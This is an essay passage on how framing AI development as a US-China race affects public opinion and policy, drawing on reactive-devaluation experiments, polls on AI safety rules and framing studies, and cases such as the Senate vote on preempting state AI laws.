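Listing a speaker's government posts helps listeners judge his motives, but it may also make them think less of a good proposal. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because a rival made it. Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one nation will win, reminds listeners who the rival is. It may change what voters accept and what governments do, whether or not the description is accurate.

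### The same plan from Gorbachev and from Reagan

Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues tested reactive devaluation in the 1980s with a nuclear disarmament plan under which the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons and later make further cuts. The researchers described the plan to passers-by in the San Francisco Bay Area. They told some people it was Mikhail Gorbachev's, some that it was Ronald Reagan's, and others that it came from unnamed policy analysts. When people thought it was Reagan's plan, 90 per cent said it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 per cent for the analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev.

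The terms were identical, so the 46-point gap came from the name attached to them. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats this effect as a barrier to settling conflicts in general. However, passers-by in one part of California don't represent the country, and a person can think a plan is fair without supporting it.

Later experiments also found reactive devaluation in Israel. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also thought a proposal was relatively bad for their own people when it was attributed to a dovish Israeli government. An American conservative might similarly think less of an incident hotline if Bernie Sanders proposed it, but accept the same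 hotline from President Trump.

It can be reasonable to consider who made an offer. Few pedestrians could work out which country would lose more from a cut in missiles, and Gorbachev presumably wouldn't have offered a plan that hurt his own side. His name was therefore some evidence about the plan, though the experiment can't show how much of the drop in support it justified. Similarly, a voter who can't judge an AI testing protocol has more reason to ask who proposed it than an engineer who can.

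The way leaders describe a deal can also make it more popular. *Topology of a Gordian Knot* (Assouline and Trager, 2015) reports a survey of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a negotiated settlement with Israel. Approval of the same settlement depended strongly on whether the researchers framed it as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis. Bessent may gain support at home when he says China is talking because the United States is ahead. But Chinese officials hear him too, and a deal that Americans describe as a Chinese defeat will be harder for Beijing to defend.

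### Who sees the world as zero-sum

Some people are more inclined than others to think in zero-sum terms. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) measured this inclination in about 20,400 US residents. The researchers asked whether gains for some come at the expense of others in four settings: between citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade, ethnic groups, and income classes. People who gave a zero-sum answer in one setting tended to do so in the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, with each setting counting about equally.

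People with higher scores on the index of zero-sum thinking were more likely to support redistribution of income, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. They leaned somewhat towards the Democrats, but the index mostly helped explain disagreements within each party. Scores were lower among immigrants and people whose families had risen in income, and higher among people whose ancestors had been enslaved. In a separate survey covering 72 countries, people who had grown up during faster economic growth thought in less zero-sum terms.

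The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) connects these findings to Trump's early campaigns, which set China against the United States and immigrants against the native-born. It suggests this rhetoric may have appealed to zero-sum thinkers in both parties. If so, talk of an AI race could appeal to them too. But Chinoy and colleagues measured a general outlook and did not ask about AI or arms agreements. A zero-sum thinker might oppose a deal with China and also want strict rules for AI companies, believing that the companies profit at workers' expense.

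In *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, Maoz and McCauley polled 550 Israeli Jews in 2002 and found that those who saw the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as zero-sum were more opposed to compromise. This is a correlation, so people who already opposed compromise may also have come to describe the conflict that way.

### What Americans say about speed, safety and China

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China, so the result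 doesn't reflect a sponsor's wish for caution. But the question didn't mention China, and it combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants.

In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that a majority of voters polled by the company Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, but does not say how large the majority was. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities supported stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development, so many Americans evidently want both.

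The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours AI safety rules, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. Respondents preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of how many people want a ban.

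| Pollster | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Safety rules even if slower, or speed with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
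| Pew | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is that the US leads in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Poll results on the importance of leading in AI also depend on wording. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important. Adding the "somewhat important" answers brings Pew's figure to 77 per cent, close to Gallup's. In a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, 37 per cent rated leadership "critical", as ArcaMax reported. The figures of 79, 43 and 37 per cent could all describe much the same opinion.

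Pew also found a party gap, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats calling leadership in AI extremely or very important. Only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead. Politicians who warn about losing the lead are therefore addressing many people who think the country has already lost it.

People who support working with other countries usually mean allies or friendly countries. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42 per cent chose working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent chose a few close allies, and 14 per cent chose working alone. These answers provide little evidence about whether Americans would accept an arrangement with Beijing.

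### What Chinese and European respondents prefer

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared public preferences in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random, so researchers could work out which features affected their choices. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Germans and Britons favoured international rules, Chinese respondents favoured national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

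Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. They may be less worried about AI. In a KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69 per cent of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States.

A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, suggests that people can be optimistic about AI and still support rules for it. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, and the students leaned towards seeing US-China cooperation as necessary for safe development. Yet they ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction. Such students may one day work in China's ministries and laboratories, but they aren't representative of the Chinese public.

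### What happens when a question mentions a rival

Some pollsters have asked about AI with and without mentioning a foreign competitor. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that in the 2025 Gallup survey, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was already building them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent.

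An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found a shift of the same size. After people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still preferred limits. But respondents answered the question twice, so they could see what the pollster had changed, and some may have adjusted their answers to match what they thought it expected.

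A randomised experiment avoids this problem by giving different people different messages. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes one that GovAI ran in a 2018 survey. Senator Cruz later accused GovAI of lobbying without registering. Some respondents read an article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article.

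The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article had little effect on either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI, but Hawking's had no clear effect. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many apparently saw no conflict between the policies.

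Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the results compare arguments about a race and can't show what happens when people stop hearing about one. The experiment was also run before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment in which researchers reminded some internet users in China of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. Rivalry can thus make people more willing to give something up, in this case privacy, but the study doesn't show that it makes them oppose international safety rules.

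### Did the race argument decide anything?

Race language has been common for years. *Mainframes*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Americans who most often used it to urge action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. In a wider search of more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020, CSET found that AI was described in terms of competition more often than in terms of killer robots, a gold rush or a world without work.

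Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, believes race language works. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," she told Transformer for its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies invoke national security to get rid of rules they dislike. For example, it cites Senator Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

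In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz led the effort in the Senate, and supporters warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Opponents had more immediate concerns, such as children's safety, artists' rights and states' authority. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump also cited the AI race in an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal those laws.

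Trump's 2026 order on voluntary model reviews is a more mixed case, because the race argument delayed it by less than two weeks. The argument may also have weakened the final terms, but confirming that would require comparing the drafts and finding out who asked for each change.

The race argument has been more effective when used to support spending. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for American chipmaking, and many members said the country needed it to compete with China. But the pandemic had caused a chip shortage that closed car factories, which gave Congress another reason to act.

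Both sides of the debate over chip exports use the race argument. Supporters of controls say that sales help China catch up, while Nvidia says that a ban would push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips and make the United States lose its influence. ArcaMax describes the same pattern in Congress, where both parties invoke the race to justify very different policies. Because both sides accept the race argument, it can make an issue seem urgent but can't explain why one side wins.

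### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that even if nobody was yet racing, race rhetoric could make cooperation harder, increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to neglect safety. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage countries to work together.

Others have since described how the rhetoric might affect China. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that us-versus-them language wins government support in the United States but also gives China a reason to join a race. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who questioned Anthropic's motives, says such language adds to mistrust when the two countries most need to cooperate. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, connects the rhetoric to an older history of anti-Chinese racial rhetoric.

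An obvious objection is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese and American armed forces both want the technology, and American chip controls would hurt Chinese companies just as much if no official ever used the word "race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accepted this, acknowledging in their paper that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy.

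The effect of race language depends partly on which game the two governments are playing. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state held back only if it thought its rival was more than 52 per cent likely to do the same. A speech that lowered that estimate from 60 to 40 per cent would start a race that neither side wanted. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speech would make no difference, because both states race anyway. People who think the danger from AI is high therefore have more reason to worry about race language than people who think it is low.

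The supposed goal of the race also matters. More recently, Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance, which Rendall and colleagues quote him as calling "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's 2017 goal is consistent with his view, because a country can want the best AI industry without trying to build a superintelligence. American officials who treat every strong Chinese model as proof of a superintelligence programme could persuade themselves to start one, and Beijing might then follow. Chinese interest could also grow without American prompting, and Rendall and colleagues cite reporting that people in China are starting to discuss superintelligence.

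The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the warning. The Trump administration talks about winning the race more than any government before it, yet it opened the dialogue with Beijing and agreed to the incident channel. Race language may still have limited what the administration was willing to offer. Five days after meeting Xi in Washington, Trump said he didn't want to work with him on governing AI, and gave competition with Chinese companies as his reason.
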